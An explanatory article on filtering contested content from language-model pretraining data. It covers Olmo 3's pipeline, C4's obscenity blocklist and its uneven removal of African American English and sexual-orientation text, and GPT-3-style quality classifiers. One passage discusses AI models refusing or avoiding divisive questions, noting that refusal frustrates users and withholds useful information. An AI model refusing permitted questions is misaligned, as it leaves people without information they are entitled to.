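# Filtering contested content out of AI training data: what is removed and whose values count as neutral

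## How training data is filtered, and three meanings of neutral

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing. It first learns from a body of text called the pretraining corpus, before any later training turns it into an assistant. Most of this corpus comes from the public web, which is full of spam, duplicate pages, pornography and broken code, so developers delete most of what they collect before training starts. A filter is any automatic rule or model that selects which documents to keep.

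Many of these deletions are uncontroversial. Others remove contested content, meaning text or images whose acceptability or truth is disputed between groups of people with different values. Developers seldom use that term. They call the material "low-quality", "adult", "toxic" or "unsafe", and a page can be removed under any of these labels. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, found that many developers also publish little about how they filter.

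### From web page to training text

Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a recent and well-documented pipeline. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives document counts for most stages. Suppose a page from a youth clinic's website, a leaflet on contraception for teenagers, goes through that pipeline.

A crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches, has to find the leaflet first. For web pages, Olmo 3's developers used 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free public archive from which most open training corpora come. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents. Site owners have some control at this point, because they can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held notes that more and more sites now use it to keep their pages out of AI training. Extraction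 software then removes menus, code and other clutter and keeps the running text, so little of the leaflet is left if it consists mostly of drawings.

Developers next apply an address blocklist, a list of websites from which they delete every page. Olmo 3's list covers spam and adult sites. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a similar English corpus, reports that such a list cut 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion, a loss of 5.5 percent. CuraWeb's developers combined public lists with their own rules, so people outside the project partly decided what counts as adult. If one of those people listed the clinic's website as adult, the filter removes the leaflet regardless of its wording.

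Olmo 3's developers next used simple rules to remove documents that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves, or contained common spam phrases. Such rules don't refer to any subject, but they remove a larger share of pages on some subjects than on others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One set of cleaning rules, first written for DeepMind's model Gopher, removed 19 percent of pages from sites about law and 47 percent from sites about women's fashion.

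A small classifier then estimates the language of each page, and Olmo 3's developers kept only pages with English text. Lucy and colleagues found that discarding the pages that scored lowest on one common language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages mix languages, as the clinic's page would if the clinic were in Hong Kong and printed a Chinese version below the English one. In others, the software mislabels English text that contains the names of people, products or places outside the English-speaking world. By the end of these steps, Olmo 3's collection had shrunk by 84.6 percent, to 38.8 billion documents.

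Deduplication is mostly a technical matter. Olmo 3's developers first deleted exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the remaining documents, then near-copies, which made up 23 percent of the rest, and finally repeated passages within documents. This left 9.7 billion documents.

One classifier assigns each surviving page to one of 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Adult Content". Another scores the page's quality by how closely it resembles examples that the developers picked as good. For Olmo 3, these were mostly questions and answers: instruction-style exchanges, plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and conversations with AI assistants. The contrasting examples were 30 gigabytes of general web text. A leaflet in question-and-answer form might therefore score higher than a stern lecture giving the same advice.

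Developers then choose how much of each topic and quality tier to use. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixtures, predicted which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tasks, and raised the share of science, mathematics and software accordingly. The team dropped low-scoring pages and let the best appear up to seven times. The final training mix drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, one in eighty of the original collection.

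How useful a page is to a developer depends partly on which benchmark the developer wants to improve. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, searched for the mixture of topics that would most improve results on two standard tests. For MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, the search favoured science, history and health. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it favoured home and hobbies, and fashion and beauty.

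Many pipelines also have a safety stage, where developers remove text they consider harmful. The main account of Olmo 3's web data lists no separate classifier for this, only the blocklist of adult sites. *K2-V2* (2025), on another open model, describes a similar pipeline that also removes personal details from web pages. The Olmo 3 team filtered its academic PDFs by whether each document was of a type intended for the public. This test would keep a conference paper that lists its authors' employers but remove a bank statement.

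Value judgements can enter at nearly every stage, but they matter most where someone has to decide what counts as adult, good or harmful, and which tests the model should pass. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of a quality filter as an example of how developers' values get into a finished model without anyone stating them.

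### The main kinds of filter

A blocklist filter removes pages that contain listed words or come from listed web addresses. A single listed word may be enough to delete a page, whether it appears in an insult, a court report or a medical leaflet. The method takes little computing power, and anyone who has the list can inspect it.

A quality classifier learns to score web pages by how closely they resemble a reference corpus, which is text that developers have chosen as good. Its training data usually also includes a sample of ordinary web pages for contrast. One variant needs only the reference corpus. For example, developers can train a small language model on Wikipedia, use it to measure how improbable each new page is, and discard the most improbable pages. Another variant replaces the reference corpus with ratings from a larger model. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter of this kind, is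 a small classifier trained to predict the ratings that Meta's Llama 3 gave web pages for educational value.

Developers pay or recruit annotators to rate many texts as rude, hateful or acceptable, and a toxicity classifier learns to predict those ratings. The developer also has to set a cut-off score and remove texts that score above it. Annotators do not necessarily apply their own standards. As Ziems and colleagues point out, a project manager or the client who ordered the labels often chooses which values to prioritise.

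An agreement threshold works on examples that people have already labelled, such as short moral dilemmas, and not on raw web pages. Each example needs several labels, and the filter removes any example that falls below a minimum level of agreement. If the minimum is four out of five, an example that splits annotators three to two is removed. This filter removes examples because annotators disagree about them, while the other kinds remove contested content because it resembles something else that the developer wanted to remove.

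### Less biased, or silent

This kind of filtering has two aims, which people often conflate. One is to remove hostile or prejudiced text so that the model is less biased against groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier call this harm reduction. The other is to remove disputed subjects so that the model takes no side.

The three meanings of neutral call for different deletions. A page of insults about Catholics is an obvious target for harm reduction, though it may not touch on any question of policy. A developer who wants a model with no position might delete two courteous essays, one for legal abortion and one against, even though neither contains anything hostile. The aims can also conflict. People who have suffered abuse often write about it in detail and quote what others said to them. Their accounts could help a model treat such people fairly, but a cautious developer would rather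 leave out material that is so disputed and unpleasant.

Developers can also aim for silence after training, when the model answers questions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) discusses refusal, where the model declines to answer, and avoidance, where it offers a related fact instead. Both can be fair, in their view, but refusal frustrates users and can keep useful information from them, such as what rights a minority has. A developer can lift a refusal later, but cannot so easily restore a subject that was deleted from the training data.

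There is some evidence that people will accept an answer that engages with the dispute. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Of the types of answer they compared, those that gave a short paragraph to each side's case most often won high and equal approval from both sides. They did not test refusals, so the result does not show that refusing to answer would have done worse. But a model could hardly write such an answer if its developers had removed both cases from its training data.

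### Neutral in intent, in effect, or by acceptance

Both aims appeal to neutrality, which has more than one sense. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) asked senior experts to draw up standards for judging AI answers, and concluded that neutrality depends on context and that no single scale captures it. The experts settled on a flowchart that ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". Three senses are useful for discussing filters, and political philosophers have worked on all of them.

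A filter is neutral in intent if nobody designed it to target a viewpoint. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) finds the same standard too lenient for governments. Suppose a state gives one church special privileges only because it expects this to improve public order. The policy counts as neutral in intent because no legislator has judged that church's teaching to be true or better than its rivals', but most people would call it favouritism. For filters, it makes sense to apply a stricter test and treat deliberate targeting of a viewpoint as a failure whatever the motive, including a commercial one. This test is still hard to apply from outside because it depends on the developers' intentions. Fisher and colleagues, who argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, note that nobody can fully establish what a decision-maker intended.

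A filter is neutral in effect if its removal rate, the share of documents it deletes, is similar for every group's text. An outsider with the data from before and after filtering can calculate these rates without knowing anyone's motives, so neutrality in effect is by far the easiest of the three meanings to measure. The tester still has to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate.

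Patten argues that almost no policy would pass if judged by its effects, since even basic liberties make some ways of life harder to sustain. Similarly, a filter that deleted threats of violence without error would still remove more text from a group that made more threats. Patten instead asks whether the policy itself accommodates rival ways of life equally. A sales tax of 15 percent on the goods one group uses and 25 percent on the goods its rivals use fails this test, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. By that standard, a word list applied equally to every page could still be unfair if its words belong mainly to one side's vocabulary.

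In the third sense, a rule is neutral if people on every side would agree to it. This sense comes from the idea of public reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains as the requirement that rules be justifiable to everyone they bind. A rule can meet this requirement if it rests on ideas those people would endorse on reflection, even if they don't consent to the rule today. Stray and colleagues offer a measurable version for choosing among answers. They rule out any answer if another would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. A developer could test a filtering rule the same way, though people might react differently to the rule's wording than to a sample of the pages it deletes.

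The clinic's leaflet shows how a filter can be neutral in one sense but not another. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 such leaflets and 1,000 sermons that teach that sex belongs within marriage, and a developer uses a list of sexual words to remove pornography. The filter deletes 400 leaflets and 10 sermons. It is neutral in intent, because the developer wasn't trying to remove sex education. It is not neutral in effect, because it removes 40 percent of the leaflets and 1 percent of the sermons. The clinic's staff would object to the list, while the preachers might think it sensible.

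Real filters can favour the sermons in other ways. Lucy and colleagues used a common language-identification tool to score how clearly English each page was, then kept only the top tenth. This kept 21 percent of pages from sites about God and church, about double the average.

Suppose the developer notices the gap and deletes another 390 sermons to close it. Both rates are now 40 percent, but the filter is neutral only in effect and no longer in intent, because it now targets documents for being sermons. Neither side would be likely to accept it.

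If the developer instead deletes every page on sexual morality, the removal rates are equal again, at 100 percent, and the filter targets a subject rather than a viewpoint. It is unclear whether people would accept this, since the clinic and the church might both prefer to keep their own pages in the data, even if the other side's pages stay too.

People on both sides of a dispute can also accept a rule that affects them very unequally. For example, a rule that removes any page containing a private person's medical details would remove far more pages from clinic sites, which carry patients' stories, than from church sites. Hardly anyone on either side would want the rule changed.

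## The word blocklist in the C4 dataset

In 2019 a team at Google used a word list like the one in the clinic example to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. One of the team's cleaning rules deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, as they explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or included the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". They also deleted repeats of any three-sentence passage and kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

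The filters deleted a whole page, however long it was, if it contained a listed obscenity, but deleted only the line if it contained the word "Javascript", since that line was usually a notice asking the reader to switch Javascript on. The team said that offensive language, like placeholder text and source code, was unlikely to help with the tasks they meant to test, such as translation and summarisation.

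They then trained a model, T5, on the cleaned corpus. T5 reads text in word pieces, and its English pieces came from that corpus, so it has no piece for "sex" and reads the word as "s" followed by "ex". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, noticed this while studying what C4 contains and what its word list removed.

### Lists made for other purposes

The word list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company whose programmers wanted to keep certain words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the question they used to choose words: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The programmers admit that the choice is subjective and varies between cultures, and that they can only make their best guess. Anyone may propose additions to the collection,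 which has 28 lists, including one for Klingon.

A broad blocklist does little damage when it only filters search suggestions. A designer who needs a picture for a sex-education leaflet won't see "sex" suggested, but can still type it. When the same list filters a training corpus, that entry removes the leaflet. The real list would also remove many of the sermons in the earlier example, since it is hard to teach that sex belongs within marriage without using the word.

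Some blocklists of web addresses have a similar history. Several developers use UT1, a collection of website lists that Fabrice Prigent maintains at the Université Toulouse Capitole. Schools use the same lists to control which sites pupils can open. In 2010 the French deputy Jean Glavany asked the education minister whether a commercial filter kept teenagers from the sites of the family planning service, gay associations and a condom manufacturer. The ministry didn't settle that question in its 2011 reply to *Question écrite n° 96992* in the Assemblée nationale. It left filtering policy to head teachers, who could take pupils' ages into account. It also called the Toulouse lists a national reference and pointed to an online form for requesting additions and removals.

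In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) reused UT1's adult list for OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They labelled the matching pages as adult but left them in, so that users of the corpus could decide whether to remove them. In their French data, the list matched 32,870 of 52 million pages. Suspecting that it might catch gay and lesbian content, they searched the matches for tetu.com, the site of a French gay magazine, and found 1,063 of its pages, or 3.2 percent of the matches.

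They also read the first 100 matched pages and judged 77 of them sexually explicit, though these included numerous educational pages. The other 23 were matched by mistake. Two of those were from LGBTQI+ sites, and most of the 23 seemed to be at addresses that had once belonged to adult sites. This is a small sample, taken from the top of a file. The list probably also misses a good deal of adult content, because other researchers had found a larger proportion of it in an earlier version of OSCAR than the list flagged in this one.

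Developers can correct such a list before they use it. For *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) ran the UT1 list over 832 million pages. It matched 0.73 percent of them, and they inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches. They found fewer than 100 sites listed by mistake, but these included blogging platforms and pop culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. A clinic with thirty pages would have fallen below the cut-off for inspection. The list's maintainers know that software can mistake sex-education sites for pornography, and Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) has a separate category for such sites, with 20 entries compared with 4.6 million in the adult category.

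### What the word list removed

Dodge and colleagues isolated the word list's effect by comparing C4 with a version that applied every other rule. Those rules cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million. The word list removed 30 million of those, or 7.6 percent, leaving 365 million.

The loss is much larger when measured in text rather than pages. The corpus shrank from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or by 21 percent. Removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule that removes a page for a single occurrence removes long pages more often.

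The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69 percent of pages were not all harmless, because some groups consisted of hate speech, and a group's main topic is weak evidence of what any single page in it contains. But the list clearly removed a great deal besides pornography, even though Stranisci and Hardmeier later found that the listed words that appear most often are pornographic ones such as "sex".

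Dodge and colleagues then tested whether the list was more likely to remove pages that mention particular groups of people. They searched for 22 identity terms and calculated, for each term, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a page's mentioning it and the list's removing that page:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / ( P(mention) × P(removal) ) ]

The denominator is how often the two events would coincide if they were unrelated. The fraction equals the removal rate among pages that mention the term, divided by the removal rate among all pages. With an overall rate of 7.6 percent, a term whose pages were removed 15.2 percent of the time would have a ratio of 2 and a PMI of log 2. A term's PMI is zero if its removal rate equals the overall rate, and negative if its rate is lower.

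The words "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual" scored highest, above the terms for race and ethnicity. Since "heterosexual" is among them, the list seems to have affected discussion of sexual orientation in general, not only of sexual minorities.

PMI cannot distinguish a pornographic page from one about marriage law, and pornographic sites use several of these words as labels, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages. Of the pages mentioning "lesbian", 22 percent were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36 percent of those mentioning "gay". Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages with these words were therefore the kind the C4 team wanted to delete. The sample was small, and even if the researchers read 50 pages for each word, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to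 35 percent for "lesbian" and from 24 to 50 percent for "gay".

### Removal rates by dialect

Dodge and colleagues classified the English on each web page by dialect, because writers seldom state their race and the researchers thought it wrong to guess. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) had built for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*.

That model learned from about 60 million tweets with known locations. Blodgett and colleagues matched each author to the racial and ethnic make-up of the surrounding neighbourhood in the US census. The model then learned word frequencies for each of four census groups, on the assumption that an author's mix of vocabularies roughly follows the mix of people living nearby. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) explain in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that a tweet can score high for African American English either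 because of where its author lives or because it uses many words peculiar to that group's vocabulary. A web page has no known neighbourhood, so the model can score it only on its words.

Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to whichever of four categories of English scored highest. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in the African American English category and 32 percent in the Hispanic-aligned category, compared with 6.2 percent in the White-aligned category and 7.2 percent in the category for other English. In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of pages were White-aligned, 0.07 percent African American English and 0.09 percent Hispanic-aligned.

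A removal rate translates into a share of the corpus as follows:

share after = share before × (1 − group's removal rate) / (1 − overall removal rate)

About 256,000 of the 365 million pages left after filtering, or 0.07 percent, are in African American English. If these are the 58 percent that survived the blocklist, there were about 441,000 before it was applied, or 0.11 percent of 395 million pages.

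In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier over both versions again and counted 447,032 pages in the African American English category before the list was applied and 280,604 after. Their starting number is within 2 percent of the estimate above, but the drop is 37 percent, not 42. The original figures are also slightly inconsistent. White-aligned and other English make up nearly the whole corpus and lost 6.2 and 7.2 percent, so the overall loss should be at most about 7.3 percent, but the page counts give 7.6. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison much. Even at 37 percent, the list removed pages in the African American English category six times as often as White-aligned ones.

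By the same arithmetic, the category would still have made up only 0.11 percent of C4 without the blocklist, so the list only partly explains its scarcity. Deas and colleagues found it scarce in all 12 corpora they examined, with shares mostly between 0.007 and 0.18 percent. FineWeb-Edu, the corpus filtered for educational value, had 0.0009 percent.

### What native speakers found

All these numbers depend on the classifier, which Deas and colleagues checked. They recruited three native speakers of African American English (their paper calls it African American Language) who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. The speakers read 1,054 texts that the classifier had labeled as African American English and judged whether each contained any identifiable feature of the dialect.

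| Classifier's probability of African American English | Pages in C4 | Share in which speakers found features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of pages in each band, the average is about 42 percent, so more than half of the texts were not recognisably African American English. Many were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which websites publish to attract search engines. The classifier is least reliable where its score is highest. This makes sense because it counts words and ignores grammar. A list of rappers' names contains many words that were common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods and no ordinary sentences to lower the score.

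The three readers thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they did find features of the dialect. Most of those texts looked machine-generated, and others were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell something.

The table covers about 60,000 pages, roughly a fifth of those in C4 that the classifier labeled African American English. For the rest, African American English was the most likely of four categories but had a probability below one half, and the speakers checked none of these pages. They did not check the Hispanic-aligned category either, so the 32 percent figure has not been tested this way.

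The measurement may also be partly circular. The word list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. If that word is common in the tweets the classifier learned from, a page containing it is more likely to be classified as African American English, and the list is certain to remove it. Part of the 42 percent may therefore reflect overlap between the list's vocabulary and the classifier's, which would make the figure less informative about pages in the dialect that contain no such words.

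The finding still holds in a weaker form. The speakers recognised African American English more often in texts the list had removed than in those it had left in. If that is true generally, correcting the classifier's mistakes would raise the removal rate. Suppose the classifier's label was correct for half of the removed pages and 40 percent of the surviving ones. The list would then have removed about 83,000 pages that were genuinely in African American English and left 112,000, a removal rate of 43 percent instead of 37.

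Evidence from grammar supports the same conclusion. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier to detect 17 constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "He at home", and all of them were less frequent after filtering with the word list. The omitted "is" had been the most common of the 17 and became much rarer. This test is not fully independent, because the researchers ran it on pages that the first classifier had picked out, but it does not depend on which nouns or swear words a page contains.

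The list probably removed African American English at several times the rate of White-aligned English. The 42 percent figure applies to pages with a certain vocabulary and is not the share of Black Americans' writing that C4 lost. The classifier's errors do not affect the results for sexual orientation, which were obtained without it.

### Did the list do its job?

The speakers also rated whether each text with features of the dialect reinforced a stereotype about its speakers, and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to produce it. Stereotyping and inappropriate texts were both more common before the word list was applied than after, so the list did remove some demeaning text, as its users intended. The speakers judged 28.9 percent of the remaining texts inappropriate and 24.5 percent stereotyping. Many of these contained listed words with asterisks or altered spellings,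 which an exact match misses.

These ratings are weak evidence either way. The three readers agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect, but no more than chance would predict on whether it was demeaning. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. Deas and colleagues attributed the disagreement to personal perspective and had deliberately left the terms loosely defined.

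Dodge and colleagues recommend against using any word blocklist to filter web text. They argue that whether a word offends depends on who says it and to whom, and that a page can be hateful without containing any listed word. Some developers still use blocklists. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which presents a multilingual model, describes filtering web pages with C4's rules, including the one on toxic words, and mentions toxicity labels based on the UT1 lists.

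### Sixteen later filters

Most newer filters score whole pages instead of matching single words, but they can still favour one dialect over another. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, including language detectors, a toxicity classifier, quality classifiers and large models that rate pages on request. They compared the average scores for 235,490 web pages with at least a 0.8 probability of being in African American English and the same number with at least a 0.8 probability of being in White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters favoured what the researchers call White Mainstream English, the variety usual in schools and newspapers. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus, even though the researchers cite Wikipedia as an example of where White Mainstream English appears.

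The choice of pages weakens this result. In C4, speakers found features of the dialect least often in pages scoring 0.8 or more, where 31 percent of texts or fewer had them. If the new sample was similar, it contained many lists of search terms, which a good quality filter should score low. The test also compares average scores, but the number of pages a developer loses depends on the cut-off.

A second experiment used more reliable examples of African American English: 11,787 passages from transcripts of conversations between speakers, 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. The experiment included no mainstream speech, so it cannot show whether the filters favor one dialect over another, but it suggests that they score everyday African American English higher than lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, however, and Deas and colleagues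 think that the choice of sources may have more effect than the filters on how much African American English reaches a model.

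## Quality classifiers that take Wikipedia, books and popular links as the standard

OpenAI's developers chose web pages for GPT-3, a large language model, by scoring whole pages instead of searching for listed words. They trained a quality classifier to measure how closely each page resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that lightly filtered versions of Common Crawl tended to be lower in quality than hand-picked collections. The developers didn't define quality, so in practice it meant whatever distinguished their chosen texts from the rest of the web.

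### How the GPT-3 filter worked

The developers trained the classifier using Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText as good examples. WebText is a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The contrasting examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Nobody had judged those pages to be bad, and some were surely as good as anything in WebText.

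A program first reduced each page to a count of each word in it. Logistic regression, a statistical method, then gave each word a weight, which was positive if the word was more typical of the reference corpus and negative if it was more typical of the ordinary web. To score a new page, the classifier adds up the weights of its words and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference corpus. The score doesn't depend on word order or on whether the page is true.

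The developers did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 minus the page's score. A setting called α controls how strict the rule is. They chose α = 9, which makes the chance of keeping a page

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page falls to 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5, and about 0.2 percent at 0. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring pages, plus a few that were unlike the reference corpus. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and ended with 570 gigabytes.

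Other developers adapted the method. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open training corpus, reports that α = 9 would have kept 6 percent of its Common Crawl text. Its developers set α to 3 and kept 24 percent to get the amount of text they needed. They also used only Reddit-linked pages as good examples. Deas and colleagues note that Google's PaLM used much the same three sources as GPT-3. The filter for Meta's LLaMA favoured pages that Wikipedia articles cite.

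OpenAI also trained GPT-3 directly on the reference texts and repeated them. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and an enlarged version of WebText 2.9 times, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

### Who wrote the reference texts

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on the people behind these sources. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them write most of the content. Of the ten people mentioned most on English Wikipedia, seven are US presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

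WebText depends on what Reddit users like to share. In 2016, 71 percent of them were men, 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, and 43 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 19 percent conservative. OpenAI never released WebText, but in a public replica 1 percent of the websites supply 75 percent of the documents. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supply the most. Racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population in 2018 but 17 percent of newsroom staff. OpenAI did not say which books it used, but a similar collection leans towards American and British authors, especially of romances, mysteries and children's books.

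Gururangan and colleagues describe the choice of such texts as a language ideology. Sociolinguists use this term for common, often unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it, such as the belief that newspaper English is more correct than the English people speak at home. In their view, building any corpus involves adopting some language ideology, and the right one depends on what the corpus is for.

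### High school newspapers

Although the classifier's reference texts come from a narrow set of authors, it may not favour similar people elsewhere on the web. To test whether it does, Gururangan and colleagues compared one kind of text from many places. They collected 910,000 articles that student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019, and used each school's ZIP code and county to look up data on the area.

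The researchers had to rebuild the filter because OpenAI had released neither the classifier nor its training data. They trained their replica on 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, and on another 240 million words from Common Crawl. It distinguished the two sets with 92 percent accuracy on new text. Its scores may still differ from the original's, particularly because it was trained on different books.

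The replica gave a score of 0.001 to an interview in which a graduating student advises younger pupils to drink coffee and hand in their work. It gave 0.99 to a report on Nike's advertisement with Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest against police brutality. Although the subject is divisive, OpenAI's rule would have kept the report nine times out of ten.

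This was typical. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles scored from 0 to 100, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food with the same length and the same use of pronouns. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher. The filter therefore doesn't remove politics, and the researchers think it gives higher scores to subjects that are common in Wikipedia and the news.

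The classifier does give higher scores to one way of writing about politics. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. By these figures, a student's 250-word first-person article about an election would score about 23 points lower than a 1,000-word impersonal one. Topic, length and pronouns together explained about a third of the variation in scores, so other features account for much of it.

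The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and estimated the effect of each local characteristic with the others held constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | 6.9 points |
| Share of adults with a degree higher by 17 percentage points | 1 point |
| Home values twice as high | 1 point |
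| Four times as many students | about 1 point |
| Public instead of private | 1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. A school of 2,000 students in a city where a typical home costs $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees has a predicted score about 14 points higher than a school of 250 students in an entirely rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 15 percent of adults have degrees. Under OpenAI's rule, raising a page's score by 14 points makes it two to three times as likely to stay. The difference in how many articles each school loses could be larger or smaller than this, because it depends on how individual scores are spread around the average.

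Together, these characteristics explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools' student newspapers (an R² of 0.14). The sample also isn't random, because it covers schools that used one particular website template, and it probably misses the poorest and richest schools.

It is also unclear which local characteristic matters. When the researchers added the Republican share of the 2016 vote to their model, it had a strong negative effect, with a rise of 10 percentage points going with a score about 1 point lower. Home values and rural location then stopped being statistically significant. The researchers preferred the model without votes because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to influence students' writing. That is reasonable, but rural counties vote Republican so consistently that the data can hardly separate the effect of rural location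 from that of Republican voting. Whatever the cause, the filter gave lower scores to student writing from Republican areas.

### Facts, grades and prizes

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement to test whether the articles it prefers are better.

Researchers used a quality classifier to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085). With so many articles, the test would probably have detected even a small gap. One article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

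They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam in English for non-native speakers. The correlation with the examiners' grades was 0.12, so grades account for less than 2 percent of the variation in scores. The essay question affected scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. The travel question tended to draw out personal experiences.

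This filter scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than prize-winning novels and nonfiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. A developer therefore can't justify the filter's scores by saying that it removes false or badly written text.

### Ten million websites

School newspapers are a small and unusual part of the web. Lucy and colleagues tested filters on a much wider range of authors using AboutMe, the dataset of 10.3 million self-described websites. Of their ten filters, four were classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus. A fifth used a small language model trained on Wikipedia, one applied the Gopher cleaning rules, and four identified English.

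The researchers tried two cut-offs for each classifier. One kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages, and the other removed only the lowest-scoring tenth. If the filter treated a topic like the average, the first cut-off would keep 10 percent of that topic's pages and the second would remove 10 percent.

| Reference corpus | Topic with the highest share kept | Topic with the highest share removed |
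|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages, as for The Pile | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites, as for LLaMA | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia alone | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |

The results for occupations follow the same pattern. With the GPT-3 reference corpus, the strict cut-off kept 38 percent of pages from news correspondents' sites and 37 percent from game developers' sites. The lenient cut-off removed 33 percent of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24 percent from realtors' sites. With Wikipedia alone as the reference, sopranos' pages scored well and wedding planners' pages scored badly. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five of these filters, but the relationship was weak.

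Differences between world regions were often small. Gopher's rules removed 26 percent of pages from Northern Europe and 31 percent from Eastern Asia, while the gap between pages on law and pages on women's fashion was 28 points. A country's wealth was not significantly related to the scores of its pages. When the researchers compared the influence of topic, region, length and type of author, many topics had stronger effects than any of the other factors, especially on the quality classifiers. They concluded that these classifiers may mostly be selecting pages by topic.

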